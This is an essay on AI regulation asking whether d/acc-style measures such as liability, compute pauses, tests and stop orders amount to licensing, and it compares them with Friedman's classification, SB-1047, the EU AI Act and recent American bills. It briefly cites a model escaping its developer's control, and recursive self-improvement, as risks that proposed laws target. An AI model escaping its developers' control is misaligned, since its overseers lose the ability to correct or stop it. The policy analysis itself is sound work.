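# Whether Decentralized AI Enforcement Mechanisms Amount to Licensing in Disguise

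## Defensive accelerationism and the rules it would accept

Defensive accelerationism (d/acc) is a programme for speeding up inventions that protect people and spread power, without relying on a central authority to keep everyone safe. Vitalik Buterin named it in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He had earlier created Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a shared record that many independent computers keep with no single operator in charge.

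Artificial intelligence is the hard case for d/acc because Buterin thinks advanced AI might wipe out humanity, but also fears any authority strong enough to stop developers from building whatever they like. He did not say which restraints he would accept until January 2025. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) chose liability for harm and, if that proved too weak, a way to pause the hardware that AI runs on. Writers with similar aims have proposed compulsory insurance, technical standards and certification. Most of these measures need a court, a statute or an inspector to bind anyone who has not agreed to them. This raises the suspicion that d/acc ends up with licensing under another name. A licence is permission that a particular applicant must get in advance for something otherwise forbidden. The suspicion combines two separate charges, that the rules are licences and that they concentrate power.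 A rule can be a licence without concentrating power, or concentrate power without being a licence.

### What the "d" stands for

Buterin says the "d" in "d/acc" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or "differential". The last term comes from effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good. Its writers had argued for differential technology development, which means speeding up technologies that make the world safer and slowing down those that make it more dangerous. Defence includes air filters and quick vaccines against pandemics, secure software against hackers, and systems such as Community Notes, which attaches a correction to a social media post when users from opposing political camps approve the correction.

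Buterin ties the words together by arguing that people can govern themselves without a strong protector where defence is easy. His examples are Switzerland and the upland societies of Zomia in Asia, both sheltered by mountains. Where attack is easy, he expects a period of fighting and then rule by the strongest.

In 2025 Buterin defended the combination of decentralisation, defence and acceleration by considering what happens when each is missing. Decentralised acceleration with no preference for defence leaves a constant risk of catastrophe, or of somebody posing as a protector and never leaving. Defence under central control depends on the centre being safe, and he thinks the danger often starts there. One of his examples is the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. Decentralised defence without acceleration gives up the benefits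 of growth and is unstable, since whoever cheats gets ahead. He grants that holding technology back sometimes works for a while, as it has so far with nuclear weapons.

Nearly all of this concerns what to build. In the 2023 essay, Buterin wrote little about what to prevent or who should prevent it. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen noticed a version of this gap within two days. Buterin had written that profit-seeking alone would not select the right technologies. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Nielsen (2023) asked what changes to markets would do so, and observed that Buterin did not really specify any.

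A story in Buterin's 2023 essay partly explains why. He had advised Gitcoin Grants, a scheme in which many small donors decide how to share out money among public projects. Donors could signal that a project was good for everyone, but not that it was harmful. So he proposed negative contributions, which would let donors pay to reduce the funding of projects they objected to. Many people hated the idea. Buterin concluded that decentralised ways of dealing with harm are socially very hard to create, and that this is one reason why even democratic organisations often leave such decisions to a central board. This is awkward for d/acc, because although a crowd can fund vaccines, it is much less clear that it can tell a company to stop.

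### Tools, agents and the pull towards agents

Buterin proposes favoring AI tools over agents. A tool responds to a person who keeps directing it, while an agent pursues a goal through many steps with little or no human direction. In his example, a program can produce a finished image from one instruction, or it can pass a draft back and forth with an artist, each correcting the other. In the longer run, he wants brain-computer interfaces to connect people and machines more closely, until superintelligence (an intelligence far beyond any human's) is their joint product.

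Buterin has two reasons. If people give feedback at each stage, they will be less tempted to hand the high-level planning to a machine, so the machine will be less likely to do something nobody wanted. He also argues that a world run by separate superintelligent AIs, even benevolent ones, would leave people in the position of pets.

A preference of this kind is not enough, because some developers will gain by building agents anyway. Rob Wiblin raised this problem in a 2024 interview with Buterin on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. Nobody who wanted to cross the Atlantic as fast as possible would build an aircraft around a live bird, Wiblin said, because the bird would slow it down, and a human brain inside a fast AI system may do the same. The pressures that make firms and armies adopt AI would then push them to drop the human. Buterin replied that intelligence differs from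 flight because much of it consists in dealing with other people, which humans have evolved to do, and because today's AI systems learn from what humans have written. But he conceded that competition might erode the human advantage. Wiblin thought the outcome depended on whether anyone could ban fully separate AI and require the hybrid, which he called a heavy lift.

Nielsen was less sure that competition must win, because people still contest the world chess championship even though chess is fiercely competitive and programs are far stronger than any human. The caveat is fair, but the example seems to me to support the other side. Human championships survive because organisers enforce a rule that keeps the programs out.

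AI Pathways, the most detailed attempt to picture these futures, faces the same difficulty. Foresight Institute, a non-profit, launched the project in 2025 with two scenario reports by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers. One describes a "Tool AI" future, in which powerful but controllable systems with limited agency deliver most of the benefits that people expect from artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that matches humans across most kinds of intellectual work). The other describes a d/acc future of decentralised and defensive technologies. Buterin was among those who gave interviews or feedback for the d/acc report, but that does not mean he endorses it.

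The launch announcement describes the Tool AI world as the result of a choice to focus on such systems, but it names no body that would hold a reluctant developer to that choice. In the d/acc scenario, the passages on energy rely on profit, with local solar and battery systems spreading because their owners can earn money from the grid. Profit could plausibly motivate people to build defences, but it gives no one a reason to abandon a lucrative agent.

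Readers' reactions to the launch suggest a wide gap between preferring Tool AI and being willing to ban AI agents. One reader quoted the Tool AI report as finding that nearly every expert interviewed preferred a Tool AI future, at least for the near term. He compared this with his own survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a ban on AI agents received one vote out of 39. The comparison is rough, as he admitted, because his question implied a permanent ban. A project member replied that the interviewees mostly saw Tool AI as an interim arrangement that kept later options open.

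### Slowing the dangerous work

Some who share Buterin's distrust of central power, such as the technologist Ramez Naam, see little need to forbid anything. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) calls concentration of power the greatest risk and favours spreading AI as widely as possible. He would reconsider if he believed that a model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. Buterin already takes that risk seriously. In the 2024 interview, he put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, at about 8 or 9 per cent. Their different views of this risk probably explain much of their disagreement about restraint.

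D/acc had always left some room for the state. In 2023 Buterin described it as a pragmatic libertarianism, willing to accept government intervention now, at least where cultural pressure fails, to prevent a much worse loss of freedom later. But he had no particular intervention to propose. When Wiblin said he could not think of a safety policy that people who distrust all authority could accept, Buterin called the problem challenging. He praised the British government for learning to evaluate AI models before regulating them much, and he warned that a government that acts too early will have cried wolf.

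The objection that moved him further came from people who work on AI safety. They said defensive technology is fine if strong AI is fifty years away, but if AGI is three years away and superintelligence three more, somebody also has to slow the dangerous work. Buterin called this the most compelling argument against his first essay and admitted that the essay had offered only vague appeals on the point. He then asked which regulation he would support if the risk were high and the time perhaps five years. His answer is therefore meant for the worst case, since his own forecasts ranged over 5, 50 and 500 years.

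Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable models of its time, which so far has taken a great deal of compute. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its parameters, the numbers set during training, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter it.

Buterin began with the flaws he saw in SB-1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety testing from developers whose models cost more than $100 million to train. He disagreed with opponents who called it a threat to open source, since even Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model, probably fell below the threshold. But he thought the threshold would become outdated, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had just trained a leading model for a reported $6 million and costs were moving from training models to running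 them. He also thought militaries were the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and he expected any government to exempt its own military from its safety rules.

Buterin put liability first because it depends least on a fixed threshold that changing technology could make obsolete. Whoever causes damage pays for it. He would place the burden chiefly on users, though wealthier companies could also be held liable. He admitted that this does nothing about militaries and others who are above the law.

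He would support hardware controls only if someone convinced him that the world needed something more "muscular" than liability. The controls would make it possible to cut the world's available compute by roughly 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment, for instance by making industrial AI chips depend on regular authorisation from several international bodies. Ordinary computers would be exempt. He had already suggested in the interview with 80,000 Hours that AI regulation should explicitly exempt anything that runs on realistic consumer hardware. Such an exemption would preserve most of the benefits he values in open models, such as keeping one's data private and owning a system that no company can withdraw, because those benefits come mainly from models small enough to run at home. He did not expect the exemption to win over the frontier companies.

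Both measures are meant to give defences time to spread, and Buterin describes them as imperfect stopgaps. He thinks a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do today. If so, a rule that applies only to large machines would stop covering any given capability within about five years, unless enforcers extended it to computers in people's homes, which he wants to avoid.

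By late 2026 Buterin was recommending delay for less dramatic reasons. Frances (2026), in *Crypto Bubble Check*, reports a post he made on 8 November, days after voters in ten American states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres. Buterin argued that slowing the growth of compute would sacrifice little, since better algorithms would let existing data centres do in four years what larger ones could do in two, and that the world needed the time to strengthen its defences against cyberattacks and biological threats. He thought a slowdown would be good on balance, but in the quoted passages he does not choose among the bans and moratoriums that might produce one.

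Buterin does not propose compulsory insurance or certification in his 2025 essay, though people often bundle them with his programme. He does mention registering AI hardware and verifying its location, but as other people's ideas for carrying out a pause. If one of these schemes turns out to be a licence, we learn more about the kinds of policy d/acc attracts than about what Buterin has committed himself to.

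### What Buterin has said about licensing

Buterin's most direct remark dates from 2023, when he wrote that regulators were focusing on licensing schemes and other requirements that would restrict AI development to fewer people, and that the public was pushing back because nobody wanted to see something so powerful monopolised. He accepted that such proposals might reduce the risk of extinction, but feared they would also make a permanent totalitarian lock-in more likely.

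He cited nine of his own social media polls as evidence of public opinion. He had asked whether people would rather see advanced AI delayed by ten years or monopolised by a single group with a ten-year lead. Delay won all nine polls, seven of them by at least two to one. I would not put much weight on these results, because the samples were small, the respondents were self-selected, and the question was about a monopoly, whereas a licensing authority may issue one licence or many.

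None of this amounts to rejecting every form of licensing. In the same essay he criticised the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a medicine before an American company can sell it, for being far too ready to delay or block approvals. He was objecting to how the agency uses its power, and did not call for its abolition. He also wondered whether people might prefer an agreement that banned extremely advanced AI research outright, perhaps with an exception for biomedicine, and required whatever remained legal to be open source. Such a ban would forbid more than licensing does, but no official would choose among applicants, except perhaps where exceptions applied.

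The 2025 essay supports the same reading. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had urged the United States to win a decisive lead in AI and then force China to accept limits on its hardware. Buterin answered that if limits are necessary, they should apply to everyone equally. He relies on the same principle in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), where he objects to letting the "good" companies race ahead. He therefore seems to object more to selective permission than to prohibition. These passages leave open whether he would object to a licence that the issuer had to grant to anyone who passed a published test.

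## What makes a rule a licence

Two features make a rule a licence. The first is a default ban, which forbids the activity to everyone who lacks permission. The second is a prior decision, in which somebody approves or rejects each applicant before they may start. Driving has both, because nobody may drive on a public road without a licence and an examiner passes or fails each learner. The law against reckless driving has neither, because it forbids a way of driving, and careful drivers don't need anyone's permission to comply with it.

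A quick test of whether a rule is a licence is what happens if the authority never replies. An applicant for a licence may not proceed without an answer, while under most other rules people may go ahead. American drug law has both kinds of rule. A company that wants to try a new medicine on people must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and wait 30 days, after which the trial may begin unless the agency has put it on hold. But the company cannot sell the medicine until the agency approves it, however long that takes. The rule for trials is close to a licence because the agency sees every application and can stop any trial, but it has to act to do so.

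### Registration, certification and money

The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known classification of such controls in the ninth chapter of *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), which is about occupations such as medicine. He ranked three kinds by severity. Under registration, the mildest, people who practise a trade must put their names on an official list, perhaps for a fee, and the official cannot refuse a name. Under certification, an agency vouches for people who have shown some skill, but everyone else may still practise. Friedman gave the example of accountancy, where in most American states anyone could work as an accountant but only those who had passed an examination could call themselves certified public accountants. Under licensure, the most severe, people who practise without permission face a fine or jail.

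Certification leaves the choice to the customer, which works well enough when the customer bears the risk. But Friedman recognised that a bad doctor might start an epidemic and harm people who never chose him. He thought this was the argument for licensing that a liberal had to take seriously, though he still opposed medical licences. Dangerous AI largely poses the same problem. A certificate can help a hospital decide which model to buy, but it doesn't protect people from someone who uses an uncertified model to design a virus.

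Governments can also use money to restrain people without judging them individually. Anyone who pays a tax may proceed. A bond is a sum that someone deposits beforehand and forfeits if they cause harm. It is more like a licence than a tax is, because the law may forbid the activity to anyone who has not made the deposit, but the official who collects the money does not choose among depositors. If the money has to come from a surety company that can turn people away, however, the company does choose. Under liability, nobody has to ask permission beforehand, and a court orders whoever causes harm to pay for it.

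### How much power the issuer has

Some licences give their issuers very little power. An issuer has more power when it can refuse a qualified applicant, when it can add conditions or revoke the licence later, and when the applicant has no other issuer to turn to.

American permits to carry a concealed handgun are all licences, but states have differed in how much discretion officials have to refuse one. In a "shall-issue" state, officials must give a permit to anyone who meets the published conditions. In a "may-issue" state, they could refuse an applicant who had not shown a special need, until the Supreme Court ruled against New York's version in 2022. Having more than one issuer can limit the power of each. A new American bank can seek its charter from the federal government or from a state, so a hostile official in one office cannot necessarily stop it from opening. The power to revoke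 a licence or refuse to renew it affects people who already have one. A broadcaster whose licence is due for renewal has a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator, even if the regulator hardly ever refuses anyone.

*The Permit Power Revisited* (2014), by the law professors Eric Biber and J. B. Ruhl, adds a distinction that Friedman's ladder lacks, between specific and general permits. An agency issues a specific permit to one applicant after examining that applicant's project. For a general permit, the agency describes a class of activity and its conditions once, and anyone whose project fits the description may go ahead, sometimes after sending a notice. The US Army Corps of Engineers uses general permits for many small projects that fill in wetlands and specific permits for projects likely to do more damage. Biber and Ruhl treat the two as ends of a range, so an agency can also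 design something in between.

A pure general permit is not a licence in the strict sense, even if the statute calls it one, because it lacks the prior decision. This matters for d/acc because Buterin's objection to selective permission is strongest against specific permits issued with wide discretion and much weaker against a general permit, which treats everyone who fits the description alike.

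### Two meanings of "in disguise"

One kind of disguised licence is a licence under another name. Suppose a statute requires AI companies to "notify" an office before they train a large model, and forbids them to start until the office confirms that the notice is complete. If the office decides case by case what counts as complete, it is issuing licences. The other kind is a rule that lacks the defining features of a licence but keeps out the same people a licence would.

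A tax that only a few firms can pay is different from a licence, even if both admit the same firms. Suppose one country charges a tax of $10 billion on every large training run, which only three firms can pay. In a neighbouring country, a licensing office admits the same three firms and rejects everyone else. The two industries look identical until a fourth company finds a rich backer. In the first country, the company can pay the tax and start work, and no official can stop it because its founder insulted the president. In the second, the office can still reject the company, however much money it has. The office can also press its three licensees for favours, whereas the tax collector has nothing to offer them in return.

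The tax is worse in that it would keep out a gifted university laboratory that has no money, which a licensing office could admit. The remedies also differ, since the country with the tax needs a lower rate, while the country with the licensing office needs to bind its officials to published criteria. If parliament lets the finance minister waive the tax for projects of national importance, the tax becomes a licence for those who cannot pay it, because they may proceed only if the minister agrees.

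A critic who shows that only the largest companies could afford to comply with a rule has found a real and perhaps serious problem, but has not shown that anyone has the power to choose who enters the market.

### Proposals that ask for licences openly

Licensing entered the American debate about AI as an explicit proposal. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license AI work above a certain scale of capability and could revoke those licences. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework in which an independent body would license the developers of sophisticated general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT-4. Developers would have to test models before release, manage their risks and report incidents.

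*Frontier AI Regulation* (Markus Anderljung and colleagues, 2023) argues that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use, and that a model can spread quickly if somebody steals or publishes it. The risk of spread is the best reason to decide beforehand whether to allow a model, because no regulator can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. The paper proposes safety standards, a duty to register and report, and some means of making developers comply. The most demanding means it considers is licensing the deployment of frontier models, and possibly their development.

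Altman later changed his position. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before companies released powerful AI would be disastrous.

The clearest licence now before Congress is in a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced development until a new federal agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. The permanent ban is not a licence, because no applicant could ever get permission. Teknofilo's *La carrera de la IA podría tener un nuevo freno* reports that the pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold that would change each year. The pause is not a licence either, because until it ended nobody could train or modify such a system except to remove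 dangerous capabilities or disable it.

After the pause, companies would need government authorisation to develop or distribute qualifying models and a further approval before deploying them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. They could also lose their authorisation. The bill therefore has both defining marks of a licence, a single issuer and a power to revoke, though Teknofilo mentions a route of appeal. How much discretion the department would have to refuse a qualified applicant depends largely on rules it has yet to write.

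*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported the proposal in September, when it was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress. Democrats will control both chambers from January, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), and TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders plans to revive the bill then. It would still face opposition from the White House, as President Trump has resisted calls for regulation.

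### Proposals to stop a dangerous model

Several other proposals would let a government stop a model without clearly requiring every developer to ask permission first. The most prominent comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, written on 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside each company, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the frontier.

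The testing element is the most likely to produce a licence. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes compulsory tests by the government or by assessors it has approved. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to society, the authorities could follow a clear procedure to block its release, its training or its use inside the company. Whether this amounts to licensing depends on what happens when the tests are late. The government is issuing licences if the developer has to wait for a pass, but has a veto if the developer may release the model anyway. Amodei has written only an outline, and a bill based on it could do either.

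The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, has the opposite worry, that compulsory tests may be ineffective. He points out that the big companies already test their models. A test that nobody can fail is not much of a licence, because approval is a formality.

The speed limit resembles the FDA's rule for drug trials. A company would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and a regulator could extend the wait. A fixed delay treats every company alike, but a regulator that could keep extending the delay for one company and not for another would have much of the power of a licensing office.

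According to ПРАЙМ's *Глава Anthropic предложил пять принципов законодательного регулирования ИИ* (2026), Amodei offers two ways of controlling the pace. A law could cap the compute companies use for AI research and development, or forbid models that reach certain capabilities without a matching improvement in safety. He prefers the capability rule because it rewards companies for making their models safer. That rule is also much closer to a licence, because somebody would have to judge whether each new model was safe enough for its abilities, whereas an inspector could enforce a uniform compute cap by measuring how much each company used.

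On the same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and they want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. They do not say who would enforce these limits. The limits would be a licence if a government agency had to approve a company's safeguards before it could proceed, but self-restraint if each company judged its own.

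A bill that Anthropic quietly showed lawmakers in October is easier to classify. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that independent evaluators would assess the most advanced models and have 72 hours to notify the Department of Commerce of any imminent danger. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. The danger would have to be a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. If the evaluators, the department or the judge did nothing, the model would stay on the market, so the bill creates a stop order that the government has to win in court rather than a default ban.

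Two other proposals would create powers to stop models. In July, Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) described a bill sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working on a broader draft in September. That draft would combine a duty of care for AI companies with a power to block unsafe models, and would override state AI laws. A power to block can exist with or without a requirement that companies wait for clearance, and the draft is a licence only if it includes that requirement.

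The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), from Hawley and Blumenthal, is the hardest of the bills to classify. The two senators had asked for licensing by name in 2023. Their bill would set up an evaluation programme for advanced AI in the Department of Energy. It would impose a default ban, under which nobody could deploy an advanced system without complying with the developer's duties under the programme, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. Whether officials would also make a prior decision depends on what compliance involves. If a developer complies by handing over information and taking part in tests, the duty is closer to a demanding form of registration. If officials can hold a developer out of compliance until they are satisfied with the results, the duty is in effect a licence.

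The US government can already stop a model without a licensing scheme or any of these bills. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA, although Congress had passed no federal AI law.

### California's SB-1047

The California bill that Buterin discussed in 2025 drew many complaints that developers would need the state's permission. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, denied this. The bill changed considerably between its introduction in February 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom's veto that September, so the complaint has to be checked against both the original and final versions.

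The first draft came closer to a licence. Before training a very large model, a developer had to determine whether it could reasonably rule out certain hazardous capabilities. If so, it would certify this under penalty of perjury to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. If not, the developer could still train the model, but had to secure it, be able to shut it down, follow official guidance and test it. The developer then had to withhold the model from public use if an unreasonable risk remained.

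A developer who signed such a certificate would have taken a legal risk, and a cautious one might have asked the Division's opinion first. But the draft involved no prior decision by the Division, which had no power to approve or reject the model. The developer made the judgement itself, and the state's attorney general could challenge it in court.

The final text was further from a licence. Legislators removed the Frontier Model Division and the threat of perjury. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. This ban resembles the law against reckless driving, because developers would have had to judge, at their own legal risk, whether a release was dangerous.

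SB-1047 was therefore not a licence under another name in either version. The claim that it would have excluded the same people as a licence is stronger for the first draft, which set its threshold by compute or equivalent performance and so could in time have reached smaller developers. The claim is weak for the final version, which set the threshold at $100 million in training costs, because a developer who could spend that much could probably afford the paperwork. California later adopted a milder law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which relies mainly on published safety frameworks and incident reports and does not require developers to get the state's approval before releasing a model. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and others, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, covers the law's first year.

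### Europe's power to withdraw a model

The European Union's AI Act is a test of the definition because it gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, great power over companies that never had to ask its permission. A company may put a general-purpose model on the European market without the Commission's approval, but it must document the model. If training used more than 10^25 operations, the law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, so the company must notify the Commission within two weeks and assess and reduce the risk. The notice works like registration because the company does not have to wait for a reply.

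Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model and request that the company make changes, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission makes decisions about particular companies, as a licensing office would, but this is not a licence because there is no default ban, and a company is free to release its model before the Commission decides.

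This power nevertheless has all the features that make a licence issuer powerful. Only the Commission can use it across the European market, and the Commission has some discretion over what counts as a serious risk and can attach conditions or force a withdrawal. After a forced withdrawal, the company can hardly bring the model back until the Commission is satisfied, so for that company the rule now works much like a licence.

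Companies can anticipate this, so one that depends on European sales may well consult the Commission before releasing a model, even though the law does not require it to. The Commission could then influence models that it never formally restricts.

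## Why licensing is said to concentrate power

A licence creates a gatekeeper, meaning any public or private body whose refusal stops someone from acting. People who oppose licensing AI have five worries about that gatekeeper. It might refuse rivals or dissidents. Established companies might capture it. The cost of meeting its requirements might shut out small developers. It might have to monitor everybody's computers. The state behind it might exempt itself.

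Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, made an early and full statement of the case in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a response to *Frontier AI Regulation* by Anderljung and colleagues. He argues that a company that holds a model can retrain it, study its workings and put it to any use, while customers who use it through the company's website get only what the company allows. The company can also use the model to build a better one, so its advantage grows. Licensing model development would therefore determine who gets this advantage, and Howard concludes that the licensing board could become the most powerful group in the world.

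That conclusion seems too strong. A board that can refuse permission still cannot build or run a model, and by Howard's account most of the power lies with the companies that can do both. The board's share of the power depends on how much discretion it has to refuse permission.

Howard also says that his argument matters mainly if AI becomes the most powerful technology in history. If progress stalls well before that, he thinks a captured regulator would be regrettable but tolerable. But a reckless developer would also be most dangerous if AI became that powerful, so the assumption strengthens the case for licensing as well as the case against it.

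Howard accepts some prior approval. He would regulate risky uses of AI, and he wants advance safety checks and audits for some systems that connect to sensitive infrastructure. If an operator has to wait for a pass before connecting the system, that is a licence. But he rejects licensing the development of general-purpose models, which he compares to computers and pens because nobody can guarantee that they will never cause harm.

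The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a related case in *Licensing Is Neither Feasible nor Effective for Addressing AI Risks* (2023). Howard lists the five risks they see if only a handful of companies can build the best models. One security flaw could affect everyone, and one model's mistakes could recur everywhere, so that a job applicant wrongly rejected by one employer's software is also rejected by the next employer's. The companies could also decide what speech is acceptable, influence people's opinions, and capture their regulator. Apart from capture, these risks follow from having few companies, whatever the reason, so they count against licensing only if a market without it would have more companies.

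### Refusing rivals and dissidents

Naam's example is Pope Alexander VI, who warned in 1501 that printing presses could spread evils as well as useful books, and claimed full control over them. His decree was a licence in the strict sense, because it forbade printers in four German church provinces to print anything without their archbishop's permission. Naam thinks the pope was right to see the press as a threat to the Church, but not to the world. Sixteen years later, printers spread Martin Luther's theses across Germany.

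England's licensing of printing shows how a government and an industry can both gain from a licence. In 1557 the Crown gave the Stationers' Company, the guild of London's printers and booksellers, a near-monopoly of printing, which protected its members from competitors. In return, the guild helped the Crown censor by searching for and seizing unauthorised books. The arrangement lasted in various forms until 1695, when Parliament let the last licensing act lapse. A government could strike a similar bargain with a few AI companies whose chatbots answer a large share of the public's questions about politics.

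Supporters of licensing can reply that a government could license models based on their physical dangers without regulating the opinions in their output. Driving examiners, for example, do not consider a learner's politics. The history of American airlines suggests that the effects of licensing depend heavily on what the licensing body is allowed to consider.

From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided whether "public convenience and necessity" required another airline on a route between states. In 1975 a Senate subcommittee reported that between 1950 and 1974 the Board had received 79 applications from companies wanting to enter scheduled domestic service, and had granted none. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas needed a safety certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration but not the Board's permission, and they often charged about half as much as the regulated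 airlines did over similar distances.

Congress opened airline routes to competition in 1978, and new airlines entered even though the Federal Aviation Administration could still ground unsafe ones. Safety licensing was therefore compatible with open entry. The established airlines had instead been protected by the Civil Aeronautics Board's power to decide whether the country needed another competitor.

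An AI licence limited to safety would formally avoid that question. But no one yet understands what makes a new kind of AI model safe nearly as well as inspectors understand aircraft safety. A vague safety standard would let officials reject a company for reasons they did not write down.

### Capture by the companies already there

A regulator is captured when it comes to serve the companies it oversees. Howard sees AI licensing as a likely route to capture, and he points out that many contributors to *Frontier AI Regulation* had connections with OpenAI or Google. He also warns that officials who do not understand AI have little choice but to defer to the industry.

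In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Neel Guha and colleagues assess disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They question whether governments have the technical and institutional capacity to run such schemes, and stress that the aims of regulation conflict. Strict licensing meant to improve safety, for example, may reduce competition. Officials who lack expertise would have to make that trade-off with advice from companies that benefit from less competition.

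Occupational licensing offers some evidence about who ends up controlling a licensing system. *Foxes at the Henhouse* (2017), by the law professor Rebecca Haw Allensworth, examined the statutes behind more than 1,700 American state licensing boards. For 85 per cent of the boards, the law required a majority of members to be active in the profession the board licensed.

In North Carolina, for example, most members of the state dental board were practising dentists. After dentists complained about cheaper competitors, the board told non-dentists to stop offering teeth whitening. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that a board controlled by active members of the market it regulates could not claim the state's immunity from competition law unless the state actively supervised it.

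Allensworth's count shows who sits on boards but does not measure how membership affects their decisions. A legislature could also bar AI companies' employees from a licensing board, though it would have more trouble finding enough people who understand frontier models and have never worked, or hoped to work, for a frontier developer.

The companies' own behaviour has been mixed. If they were confident of capturing a licensing agency, they would have good reason to keep asking for one, but Altman had turned against the idea by 2025. He may have changed his mind about the policy or become less confident that he could influence the regulator. Either way, a large company cannot take capture for granted.

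### Costs that shut out small developers

Even an honest regulator can reduce the number of competitors by making entry expensive. Howard argues that requiring a licence to develop frontier models would make it harder to challenge the established companies, because a newcomer would need permission before building a model as good as their existing ones.

The economists Peter Blair and Bobby Chung found in *How Much of Barrier to Entry Is Occupational Licensing?* (2019) that licensing reduced the number of people working in an occupation by an average of 17 to 27 per cent. They compared areas on either side of state borders where one state licensed an occupation and its neighbour did not. Comparing licensed occupations with unlicensed ones would mislead, because a state may license surgeons but not gardeners for reasons that also affect how many people want each job.

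This is good evidence that licences keep people out, but it does not apply easily to frontier AI. A would-be barber may be unable to afford months of unpaid training. Howard put the cost of training GPT-4 at perhaps $100 million, and a company that can raise that much can probably pay for an application. But losing one frontier developer out of five or six could matter a lot, while a state that loses a fifth of its barbers still has plenty.

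Complying with a rule can be costly even when the rule requires no licence. The European Union's privacy law, the GDPR, requires app developers to protect users' data but does not generally require them to get permission before releasing an app. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen et al., 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. It found that about a third of the available apps left after the law took effect and that the arrival of new ones fell by half. Other changes in the store may explain part of the fall, and many of the lost apps had few users. Still, the study gives reason not to assume that a market stays open just because nobody has to apply to enter it.

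A licence may set a condition that developers of open-weight models cannot meet, however much they spend. Suppose it requires a developer to show that nobody can remove a model's safeguards. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can at least try to show this. Howard argues that the developer of an open model could never offer the same guarantee, even after using the same data and methods, because anyone who downloads the model can retrain it. A subsidy for small developers would pay for their paperwork but still leave them unable to publish their models.

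### Watching everybody's computers

A ban on unlicensed training works only if someone can find those who break it. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit examined how chips in data centres could help inspectors check what developers had trained. Howard quotes Shavit's view that policing individuals' use of their personal computers would be "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds".

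Howard doubts that enforcement could be limited to data centres. Gamers use much the same kind of chip as AI developers, and volunteers have pooled their home computers over the internet for projects such as Folding@home, which simulates proteins. Anyone refused a licence could try to train a model that way, so he thinks an effective ban would require monitoring all computers.

He wrote in July 2023 that gaming machines held more computing capacity than AI did. Companies have since built so many AI data centres that the reverse is probably true now. Training a frontier model also requires chips to exchange enormous amounts of data, and home internet connections are slow. A licence limited to the largest training runs might therefore catch nearly all of them without anyone inspecting home computers. Imperfect enforcement can also be useful. Tax authorities, for example, collect most of what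 people owe without watching every cash sale.

The worry about concentrated power grows as licensing covers smaller systems. If Buterin is right about how fast laptops will catch up, a government would eventually have to license computers in people's homes or let the controls lapse for older capabilities. Under d/acc, letting them lapse would be preferable, provided defences had improved by then.

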